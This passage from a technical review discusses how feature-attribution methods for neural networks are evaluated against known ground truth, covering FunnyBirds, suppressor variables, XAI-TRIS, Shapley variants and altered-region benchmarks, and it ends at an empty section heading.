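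A method's failure on a built network can therefore be real and still be weak evidence about how it performs on the networks people use. Testing on the trained network doesn't settle the matter, because the expected scores describe the intended rule. The trained network for the conflict task had an error of its own, so nobody can separate the method's mistakes from the network's departures from the rule without knowing what the network learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues concede that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, but their test assumes only that a method claimed to work on any network of a certain kind should work on these too.

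### Removing parts from a bird

Researchers can get a known reference for a trained network by measuring how the network reacts to changes. Miquel Miró-Nicolau adopted this approach after using another. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover drew images of circles, squares and crosses and computed each label from a weighted sum of how often each shape appeared. Their networks were more than 93% accurate. They argued that a network that estimates the sum correctly must have learned the sum's weights, so they took those weights as the correct explanation and checked them against LIME. This check assumes that LIME is right. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues described that assumption as widely debated and used interventions instead.

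*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of artificial birds with five removable parts. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these, chosen at random, serve as species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. The computer can render the same bird in the same scene without its beak, which nobody can do with a photograph.

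A network trained only on complete birds might change its output for a beakless one because its training included no such images, and the researchers would mistake this change for a measure of the beak's importance. The 50,000 training images therefore include birds with missing parts. The label of an incomplete bird is split equally among all the species that have its remaining parts.

For each test image, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how much the pre-softmax score of the correct species drops. They sum the attribution map over each part's pixels, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the score drops. The result depends on how this network responds, not on what the makers of the data intended.

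They also keep a more careful version of the argument from accuracy. Several sets of parts may each be enough to identify a species, so an accurate network must use at least one sufficient set, but nobody knows which. For correctly classified images, the check compares the parts a map marks with the sufficient set that fits them best, so the map isn't penalized when the network ignores redundant parts.

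Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network, though the order of the methods varied by network. All of them were weak on the rank correlation, so they tended to find the important areas without ranking them correctly. BagNet, a network that classifies by adding up evidence from small patches of the image, had the best overall score.

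### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of part j in an input x as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the network's output. For binary images, they reduced the birds to white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. For time series, they walked around each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of every point from a fixed centre. Removing a part means removing it from the picture and tracing the outline again. For tables, whose features run from 0 to 1, they lowered one feature by a hundredth.

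The networks' F1 scores were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues are right that a low score does no harm, because the definition of gⱼ contains no true label. The 0.63 is also far above what guessing among 47 species would give. A low score would matter only if the output hardly responded to the input, because every gⱼ would then be close to zero and a comparison with them would mostly measure noise.

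They compared nine attribution methods with this reference. Similarity is the overlap between two maps, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), where eⱼ is the method's score at position j. The best possible similarity is 1. The AUC measures how well the scores separate important positions from randomly drawn ones, and chance is 0.5.

| Method | Images, similarity | Images, AUC | Time series, similarity | Time series, AUC | Tables, similarity |
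|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
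| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, and RISE averages the effects of many random masks. T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE derives its explanation from artificial examples generated around the input.

On images, the two metrics rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain LIME's high AUC by its segmentation, which separates the bird from the background without finding the right parts of the bird. They attribute KernelSHAP's collapse on time series to its treating each of up to 1,251 time steps as an independent feature. The time-series reference also has a weakness, because removing a tail changes the length of the outline and so moves every later point to a different time step. The fixed centre keeps the distances comparable, but part of the measured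 change may come from this shift.

The table reference raises a question about what importance means. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.875. Without x₁ it can't exceed 0.375, so x₁ is needed for a positive answer. But lowering x₁ by 0.01 hardly changes the sum, so if the network's output is already saturated, it stays the same and x₁ gets an importance of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the gradient for this behaviour and designed integrated gradients to give credit to features like x₁. Integrated gradients has a similarity of only 0.642 here, perhaps partly because it gives them that credit.

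### When one part can stand in for another

Removing one part at a time gives misleading results when parts are redundant, as in Zhou and colleagues' function that returns true if either of two features is present. Call the two parts A and B, and let the output be 1 for true and 0 for false. With both present,

g_A = f(A, B) − f(B) = 1 − 1 = 0,
g_B = f(A, B) − f(A) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Each part gets an importance of zero, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley rule gives each part ½, because whichever is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

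If a third part, C, raises the output by 0.1 whenever it is present, the single-removal reference becomes (0, 0, 0.1), so C receives all the importance. The Shapley scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). When both maps are rescaled to add up to 1, their similarity is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, so a benchmark using this reference would rate the Shapley map as almost entirely wrong.

For example, on Hao's counter network, occlusion gives both a's in "aacb" zero because either one can form the pair with the b. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that occlusion uses only the contribution a part makes when all the others are present, so it neglects interactions that the Shapley rule takes into account.

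Redundancy is also common among the birds. A species becomes ambiguous after losing one part only if another species shares its other four. Of the 2,591 other possible combinations of parts, 3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21 share four parts with a given species. The chance that none of these 21 is among the other 49 randomly chosen species is about 67%. For about two-thirds of the species, then, any four parts identify the bird. The training labels for these species give the correct answer full probability whichever part is missing, so a perfect network would lose no probability from any single removal. Hesse and colleagues reduce this problem by using the score before softmax, which can fall while the probability stays near 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' time-series classifier outputs probabilities, so its gⱼ is more vulnerable to the problem.

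Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. They argue that every explanation has to simplify, since only the network itself is exact, and that attribution maps also score each part separately. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that no single level of simplicity is correct for the approximation. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it weakens the verdicts, because a low score may mean that a method misrepresents the network or only that it simplifies differently.

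With only five parts, we can use the exact Shapley value of each part as a fuller reference. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to include or omit the parts, so computing these values for the 500 test birds requires rendering 16,000 images. That would fix the OR example for anyone who thinks each part deserves ½. However, *MinShap* (2026) treats it as a drawback that a Shapley value can be positive for a feature that adds nothing once the others are known. Someone deciding which of two redundant sensors to remove would want such a feature to score zero.

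### Whether similar methods have an advantage

An attribution method that removed the same parts in the same way would reproduce gⱼ exactly and get a perfect score by definition. None of the nine methods does this, but some come closer than others. The gradient scores highest on tables, where the reference is nearly a gradient. RISE, which masks stretches of the series and measures the output, scores highest on time series. BagNet's success with the birds fits the same pattern, since BagNet processes patches separately and the test assumes that parts act separately. Hesse and colleagues suggest that BagNet's structure suits attribution maps.

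The resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score. KernelSHAP also works by replacing features and comes last on time series, and LIME, which switches off pieces of the image, has the lowest similarity on silhouettes. The advantage isn't necessarily unfair either, since someone who wants to know what happens when a part disappears should prefer a method that estimates that. The problem is treating a score on this one question as a measure of faithfulness in general. Comparing the methods with a single-removal reference and a Shapley reference on the same birds would show which of their rankings depend on the choice of reference.

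## The view that importance is a property of the data

Removing a single feature and computing Shapley values can give different results for a bird's tail, but both methods describe how a particular network responds to its input. Stefan Haufe and colleagues instead argue that a feature can be important only if it carries information about the label. They consider an attribution map wrong if it marks any other feature, even one the network depends on.

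Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has it if, for every feature Xⱼ and the label Y,

the method marks Xⱼ as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

The implication holds in only one direction, so a map may leave out an informative feature that the network ignores. Because the condition doesn't refer to the network, a mask of the planted evidence is the right reference by definition, and there is no need to infer from accuracy that the network uses the evidence. Accuracy shows only that the network has learned something worth explaining.

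### A feature that helps without informing

The group's main exhibit is the suppressor variable, which improves predictions although it is unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from an example with two features. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let H be standard normal noise that is independent of Y, and let

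X₁ = Y + H, X₂ = H.

The best guess of Y from X₁ alone is the sign of X₁. This guess is wrong only when the noise is opposite in sign to the label and larger in magnitude, so its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −1, which is 84.1%. X₂ alone gives 50% accuracy because it is noise. But X₁ − X₂ = Y, so a network that subtracts X₂ from X₁ is always right.

Only X₁ depends on the label, so only X₁ belongs in the mask. By the single-cue argument, a network that scores above 50% must use X₁. By the same reasoning, a network that scores above 84.1% must also use X₂, and one that scores 100% must use X₂ at every value of X₁. For instance, X₁ = 0.5 can come from Y = 1 with H = −0.5 or from Y = −1 with H = 1.5, and only X₂ can tell the two apart. Perfect accuracy in this example therefore proves that the network uses a feature outside the mask.

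Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes, but it changes how a doctor should read the glucose. At G = 130, the probability of diabetes is 99% if C was 20, 21% if it was 60, and close to zero if it was 100. A model that predicts diabetes well must therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against the disease. Shapley values show that negative effect, and a reader could take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

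### The linear benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built the same effect into images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a sum of three layers:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

The signal pattern a changes sign with the label y, the distractor pattern d varies with a random number ρ, and η is noise. The λs set the strength of each layer. The signal occupies the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper-left and upper-right corners. A classifier can estimate the distractor's strength from the upper right and subtract it from the upper left, where the two patterns overlap. The mask covers only the signal, so by the group's definition any score in the upper right is a false positive.

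They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. They raised λ₁ from 0 to 0.08 in steps, which took the classifiers from chance to near-perfect accuracy, and scored the maps at several levels without requiring a minimum accuracy. They used AUC-ROC and a precision measure that considers only the highest scores, so that a map is penalized little for omitting masked pixels the classifier may not need.

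Near-perfect classification accuracy did not guarantee accurate attribution maps. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at an AUC-ROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LRP and the shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower left, which contains only signal, than to the upper right, which contains only distractor. A few methods, including Pattern, scored highest, at close to 1. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output. In the two-feature example, the output X₁ − X₂ equals Y, so Pattern gives X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 0.

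Pattern succeeds partly because of how the mask is defined. The mask consists of the pixels that covary with the label, and an accurate classifier's output follows the label closely, so Pattern nearly recomputes the mask. A linear classifier's weights show what it uses, and its gradient is exactly those weights, yet Wilming and colleagues count the gradient's scores in the upper right as errors.

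### Tetrominoes on three kinds of background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and non-linear tasks. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- Linear: one class has a T near the upper left, and the other has an L near the lower right.
- Multiplicative: the shapes and places are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
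- Moving shapes: the T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and natural photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor.

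Clark and colleagues required a test accuracy of at least 80% before they scored any maps. They tried 20 signal strengths for each setting to find one that met the threshold, and they scored only images that every suitable classifier labelled correctly. These are the average accuracies:

| Task | Classifier | Independent noise (%) | Smoothed noise (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic regression | 89.7 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
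| Linear | Fully connected | 87.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Linear | Convolutional | 90.1 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Multiplicative | Fully connected | 85.8 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
| Multiplicative | Convolutional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 91.3 |
| Moving shapes | Fully connected | 88.9 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Moving shapes | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | Fully connected | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

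In the linear task, the signal was weaker on smoothed noise (a strength of 0.02, against 0.03), yet logistic regression was more accurate there (100%, against 89.7%). One would expect this if the classifier cancels noise by comparing pixels. It doesn't prove that the classifier uses pixels outside the mask, because the shapes have soft edges and the classifier could compare a shape's centre with its rim.

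They tested sixteen attribution methods and, as baselines, two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. Besides rank accuracy and mass accuracy, they used a metric based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to shift the map's scores onto the mask:

1 − (cost of moving the scores to the mask) / (largest distance between two pixels).

This metric penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

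In most settings, the maps scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as the group had predicted. No method was best in every setting. On smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly every attribution method in the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. For moving shapes, the maps were much better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, although the networks' accuracies on smoothed noise were 100% and 99.5%.

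The group has since turned these datasets into a public test. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a web platform where researchers upload the code of an attribution method, which is then ranked on a leaderboard. The platform supplies the trained networks, so differences in accuracy cannot affect the comparison. According to the paper, the networks should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but in practice they also use suppressors.

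### Maps that follow whatever stands out

In newer work, the same group (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *Feature salience*) asked how much an attribution depends on what the network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The first network learned to use the watermark as a clue, so its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second network's AUC stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

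The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all three networks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained 2% or 3%.

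If maps are meant to show what the network uses, high scores for both networks could be correct, because the second network may also depend on the watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which would hide a difference in sign, and they did not measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark region changes. Their results on inverted images are harder to explain this way. When they recoded the same pictures so that dark pixels had high values, several methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients may have done so because its usual baseline of zero means black in one coding and white in the other.

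### The case for reporting what the model uses

A developer has good reason to want X₂ on the map. Dropping X₂ because its score was zero would cut the best possible accuracy from 100% to 84.1%. If the X₂ sensor broke and returned unrelated noise of the same size, the existing network would be right only 76% of the time. The network relies on X₂ in the ordinary sense, so an explanation that leaves X₂ out is incomplete.

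Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of computing the expected output in a Shapley calculation when some features are unknown, and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. The conditional version averages over inputs that are likely given the known features. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any link between the two groups.

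For a bank that must tell applicants why it refused them a loan, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends being true to the model. The paper trains a logistic regression on real loans, then resets each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional scores. This result was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the weight times the distance from the average, which is exactly how much the reset lowers the log-odds of default.

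For biology they recommend being true to the data. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones. The conditional version spreads credit over the whole group, so it recovered more of the 40. In most cases, though, they prefer being true to the model, since most people want to explain the model itself.

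Others have defended one version in general. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional version because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for managing risk, because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur.

Being true to the data in this sense is not what Haufe's group asks for. Take the input X₁ = 0.5, X₂ = 1.5, whose label is −1, and compare the perfect network with a simpler one that outputs X₁ and ignores X₂:

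| Method | Perfect network: X₁ | Perfect network: X₂ | Simpler network: X₁ | Simpler network: X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline), interventional Shapley | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient and the interventional scores credit X₂ exactly when the network uses it. Conditional Shapley values credit X₂ in both cases, so they satisfy neither side. Pattern credits X₂ for the simpler network, which doesn't use it, but not for the perfect network, which does. Pattern therefore meets the group's requirement here only if the network is accurate. Replacing the network's output with the true label would remove this dependence on accuracy, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025)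 rejects this step because it would explain the task and not the model.

Haufe and colleagues reply that "using a feature" is unclear. The perfect network's output equals Y, which is independent of X₂, so in real data the output doesn't vary with X₂. It varies only if someone changes X₂ and holds X₁ fixed, and H normally changes both together. They also worry that readers will misinterpret high scores. A hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and a high score for sex doesn't show which.

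They propose that researchers first find out what a user needs to know, state it as a formal requirement, design a method that meets it, and then test the method by proof and on data with known answers. They accept that this will produce several notions of a correct explanation. In one of their examples, a developer wants to know every feature the model uses in order to remove the rest, which fits the opposing side's definition of importance. The remaining dispute is mostly about which of these questions people have in mind when they look at an attribution map.

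### Features that matter only together

The association requirement runs into trouble with tasks like XOR. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and Y = X₁X₂. Each coin is independent of Y, so a method with the statistical association property must give both a score of zero, though together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe make this point against earlier work from their own group. (They code the coins as 0 and 1, in which case each coin is associated with the product, but the point holds for −1 and 1.)

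The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. A pixel in the T is brighter than its background in half the images of each class, so by itself it is unrelated to the label. Clark and colleagues still put both shapes in the mask, which they must do for the test to make sense, and say that this agrees with the group's definition. That is true only if "associated" covers features taken together. But X₁ and X₂ in the noise example also determine the label together, so on that reading the suppressor belongs in the mask too.

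Some further rule has to separate a partner from a suppressor. This problem arises in a test case from Gjølbye and colleagues, where x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. No single feature is associated with the label by itself. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple model around one input, as LIME does, and then scores each feature by its covariance with that model's output among nearby training examples. It gives credit to x₁ and x₂ and none to x₃. This matches the intended answer but doesn't satisfy the association property. On the tetromino tasks, with networks that were at least 90% accurate, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods for XOR and moving shapes, though edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise.

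Martin and Haufe rely on causal knowledge. Their version of the Shapley rule asks how much Xⱼ says about the label when the other features in S are set by force and not merely observed:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

A glucose level that someone has set artificially carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. The glucose reading still gets credit because it is more informative once breakfast is known. In the coin example, both coins get credit. Using the formula requires knowing which features cause which, and each feature must mean the same thing in every example, which is not true of pixels. The formula also doesn't include a network, so it can't show whether a particular network has learned any of these relationships.

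### Whether the joint effective region excludes suppressors

Zhou and colleagues' joint effective region, which contains every part of an image that any manipulation changes, protects against evidence from absence but not against suppressors. Suppose someone reassigns photographs' labels at random, then brightens a patch by one unit in positive images and darkens it by one unit in negative ones. Overall lighting varies between photographs with a standard deviation of one unit and can be inferred from the unaltered pixels. If brightness is the only useful information in the patch, the patch corresponds to X₁ and the rest of the picture to X₂.

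Without the patch, a network's expected accuracy is 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy uses the region, as Zhou and colleagues guarantee. But a network using the region alone could reach at most 84.1%, so the 95% network also compares the patch with pixels outside it. A faithful attribution map would mark those pixels and score lower for doing so.

The danger depends on how the evidence enters the input. An opaque watermark replaces the pixels beneath it, so there is no original brightness to cancel. The same is true of the opaque shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues pasted on crowded scenes. Brightness changes and translucent watermarks leave the original visible. In time series, Baer's package adds the pattern to the background. If the background is independent noise, the steps outside the window give no information about the noise inside it. If it is a seasonal wave, a network can use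 those steps to work out the wave inside the window and subtract it.

Extending the region to the neighbouring pixels would include the suppressors, but in the brightness example the region would then cover the whole picture, and every map would pass. A more useful check is to train a second classifier on only the pixels inside the mask. If it is clearly less accurate than the full network, the full network probably uses something outside the mask. If it is equally accurate, the pixels outside aren't needed for that accuracy, though the full network may still use them.

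### When an accurate network's map marks the background

Someone who holds that importance belongs to the data should conclude that the method is unsuitable for finding informative features, such as signs of a disease. This conclusion requires knowing only that the network has learned the task, and higher accuracy doesn't strengthen it. The conclusion also doesn't show that the map misrepresents the network. A doctor who distrusts the network because of such a map could be rejecting one that rightly corrects for breakfast.

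Scores outside the mask don't by themselves show that the method is wrong about what the network uses. If the network is more accurate than any classifier could be using only the pixels inside the mask, it must use something outside, and a map with no scores there is wrong. Accuracy doesn't show which outside pixels matter, so the next step is to alter the marked background and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, and no other part of the input could be standing in for the altered part, the map is probably wrong.

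Mixing the two standards can lead researchers to discard a measure that is the better guide to the network. Domeniconi and colleagues used agreement with the mask to decide which automatic quality measures to trust. But Wilming and colleagues showed that measures based on removing or shuffling features give credit to suppressors, because removing or shuffling a suppressor lowers accuracy. Such a measure could disagree with the mask because it correctly detects what the network uses.

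## How attribution methods score when the network is accurate

If only the planted evidence predicts the label and the network is far more accurate than chance, the network must be using that evidence. A good attribution method should find it, so we can test a method by checking whether it does.

### Birds with an altered region

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, which are convolutional networks with 34 layers, to tell apart pairs of easily confused bird species. They reassigned the labels at random (r = 0.5), then altered every image in the positive class in one of five ways: blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, scattering random pixels over a stripe, or adding a watermark. They left the negative images unchanged. Seventy per cent of the networks passed 95% test accuracy, which is practically impossible without using the altered region.

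They ran five attribution methods on these accurate networks: the gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Almost all of each map's score should have fallen inside the altered region, however large the region was, but no method came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. On average, SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it.

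A target of 100% is slightly too strict for some of these networks. Zhou and colleagues concede that other features could distract a network with 95% accuracy, but argue that this accounts for at most 5% of errors. A faithful map could also assign some credit to suppressors in the rest of the scene when the centre is dimmed, though not when an opaque watermark covers the original pixels.

When the researchers raised r, making the bird itself a better clue, the share of attribution SHAP gave the watermark fell, as it should if the network relied more on the bird. They saw no such trend for the other alterations.

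Zhou and colleagues also trained 100 networks on alterations of varying visibility, such as watermarks in font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels, while keeping the region the same size. Visibility shouldn't affect the attribution if the network uses the alteration either way. SHAP gave larger watermarks more credit, and no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. This makes it harder to find faults in a dataset, because people tend to overlook faint artefacts. They recommend that developers first try their chosen method on a network that must use a known feature.

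### Reviews in which "a" and "the" decide

The same researchers randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative. They changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They then trained a recurrent network with an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and uses the weights to average the network's representations of the words. The weights add up to 1, and many people read them as attribution scores.

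The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that the network processes the review in both directions before the attention layer, so its representation of "beer" can already contain the information that "the" came before it. Attention on "beer" would then pass on the evidence from "the" without highlighting "the" itself.

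In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review followed the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks for each choice of half, and all were more than 97% accurate. When the decisive articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between training runs. One network attended only to the decisive articles, and a user who had trained only that one would have thought attention worked well. When the decisive articles came second, they received 12.0%, no more than the irrelevant articles, which received roughly 12.6%.

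Rationale models did much better. Such a model has one part that selects some of the words and another that classifies the review from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested two types. In the simple version, they set the models to select between 7% and 15% of the words. The selections had nearly perfect precision and recall, except that one model, set to select the fewest words, tended to pick the first few words of every review. In the harder version, with targets between 3% and 9%, almost all the words the models selected were articles, but one type often missed decisive articles and picked irrelevant ones. The design guarantees that the selection contains the decisive information, but the selection can also include words that the classifier ignores.

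These were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Current language models stack many attention layers, so the 8.6% can't be used to estimate how well attention would do in them, though the mixing of information between words is at least as big a problem there.

### Whether maps improve as accuracy rises

With random labels, the altered region must determine the network's answer on at least 20% of images when the network is 60% accurate, and on at least 90% when it is 95% accurate. A faithful map should therefore tend to assign more attribution to that region as training proceeds.

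Zhou and colleagues checked this by scoring the maps at intermediate stages of training. SHAP's score on watermarks rose steadily with accuracy. For the other methods and alterations, the trend was very mild or noisy. A flat score is not necessarily a failure, because these shares are only minimums, and a network with 60% accuracy may already respond only to the region but put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. However, a score that stays flat well below 100% is a failure by the time the network reaches 95% accuracy.

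Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, seem to contradict this. They report that classification accuracy is positively correlated with explanation accuracy. Their inputs are strings of symbols generated from short blocks according to a set of rules. In one of their examples, a string of eight symbols is positive if some block occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because the block 00 occurs three times, and the mask covers those six symbols. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. They scored SHAP and LIME only on positive strings that the forest classified correctly. The score was the share of the top-ranked symbols that belonged to the mask.

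They varied the length of the strings and the number of rules, which they call complexity, and generated 100 sets of rules for each setting. Classification performance, measured by AUC, had a correlation of 0.62 with SHAP's accuracy and 0.46 with LIME's. But complexity itself was strongly correlated with all three:

| Correlation of complexity with | 20 symbols | 25 symbols | 30 symbols | 35 symbols |
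|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification AUC | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.95 | −0.94 |
| SHAP's accuracy | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| LIME's accuracy | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

More rules make a task harder to learn and harder to explain. If complexity were the only link between accuracy and explanation quality, and the relationships were linear, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with complexity. Averaged over the four lengths, that product is 0.82 for SHAP and 0.61 for LIME, both higher than the correlations that Yalcin and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the figures in the table use averages over many datasets, which are smoother than single results. Still, the correlation of 0.62 does not imply that a more accurate classifier is easier to explain on the same task.

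Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They kept the rules fixed and increased the number of strings from 1,000 to 5,000. Classification and SHAP both improved, while LIME stayed about the same. This agrees fairly well with the bird photographs, where SHAP was also the only method to improve clearly, and only on watermarks. So higher accuracy can go with better maps, but that depends on the method and the evidence, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the maps are better.

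### Answers that depend on several objects

A watermark is a single clue. Kim and colleagues used their small images of letters and boxes to find out what happens when a network has to combine clues. They trained networks on seven rules. In two simple rules, one object decides the label: the large box or the letter. The other five involve several objects. One of them works like this:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is present too, and 0 otherwise.
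- If the large box is absent, the letter decides: 0 for A and 1 for B.

The networks were 100% accurate on every combination of objects under the simple rules and at least 90% accurate on every combination under the complex ones. Kim and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, some in several variants. A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of the total score in its attribution map fell on the objects relevant under the rule.

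Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. One variant of DeepLIFT passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Under the complex rules, only a variant of LRP passed on all such combinations, and only for the rule that both boxes must be present. The pattern was the same with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

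The good results under the simple rules are partly due to the black background. Several methods, including integrated gradients with a black baseline, multiply by the pixel's value, which is zero for black pixels, so they can't attribute anything to the background. If the relevant object is the only one in the picture, such a method gets a perfect score on any network, even an untrained one. Object size also helps. The large box has 100 pixels and the small one 16, so in an image with only the two boxes, a map that gave every white pixel equal attribution would put 86% of the total on the large box. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below the threshold on its worst combination, even under the simple rules.

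Some of the failures under the complex rules come from the definition of a relevant object. Take the rule above and an image with the large box and an A. The label is 0 because the small box is missing, so the benchmark counts the large box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. The Shapley rule also considers what the network would do without the box. Let the output be 1 or 0 for the two labels, and let u be the output for an image with neither a letter nor a large box, which never occurred in training. The box alone gives 0, the A alone gives 0 and both together give 0, so

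φ(letter) = ½[(0 − u) + (0 − 0)] = −u/2,
φ(box) = ½[(0 − u) + (0 − 0)] = −u/2.

The letter and the box receive equal credit. An exact Shapley calculation would put only half of the total on the box, so it would fail the test.

With a B in place of the A, the letter alone gives 1, and the scores become (1 − u)/2 for the letter and −(1 + u)/2 for the box. The box should now get at least half of the credit, and three quarters if u = ½. But 13 of the 15 variants did worst on this kind of image, and most of them gave the letter more credit than the box, which the definition can't explain.

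### Equal accuracy, different maps

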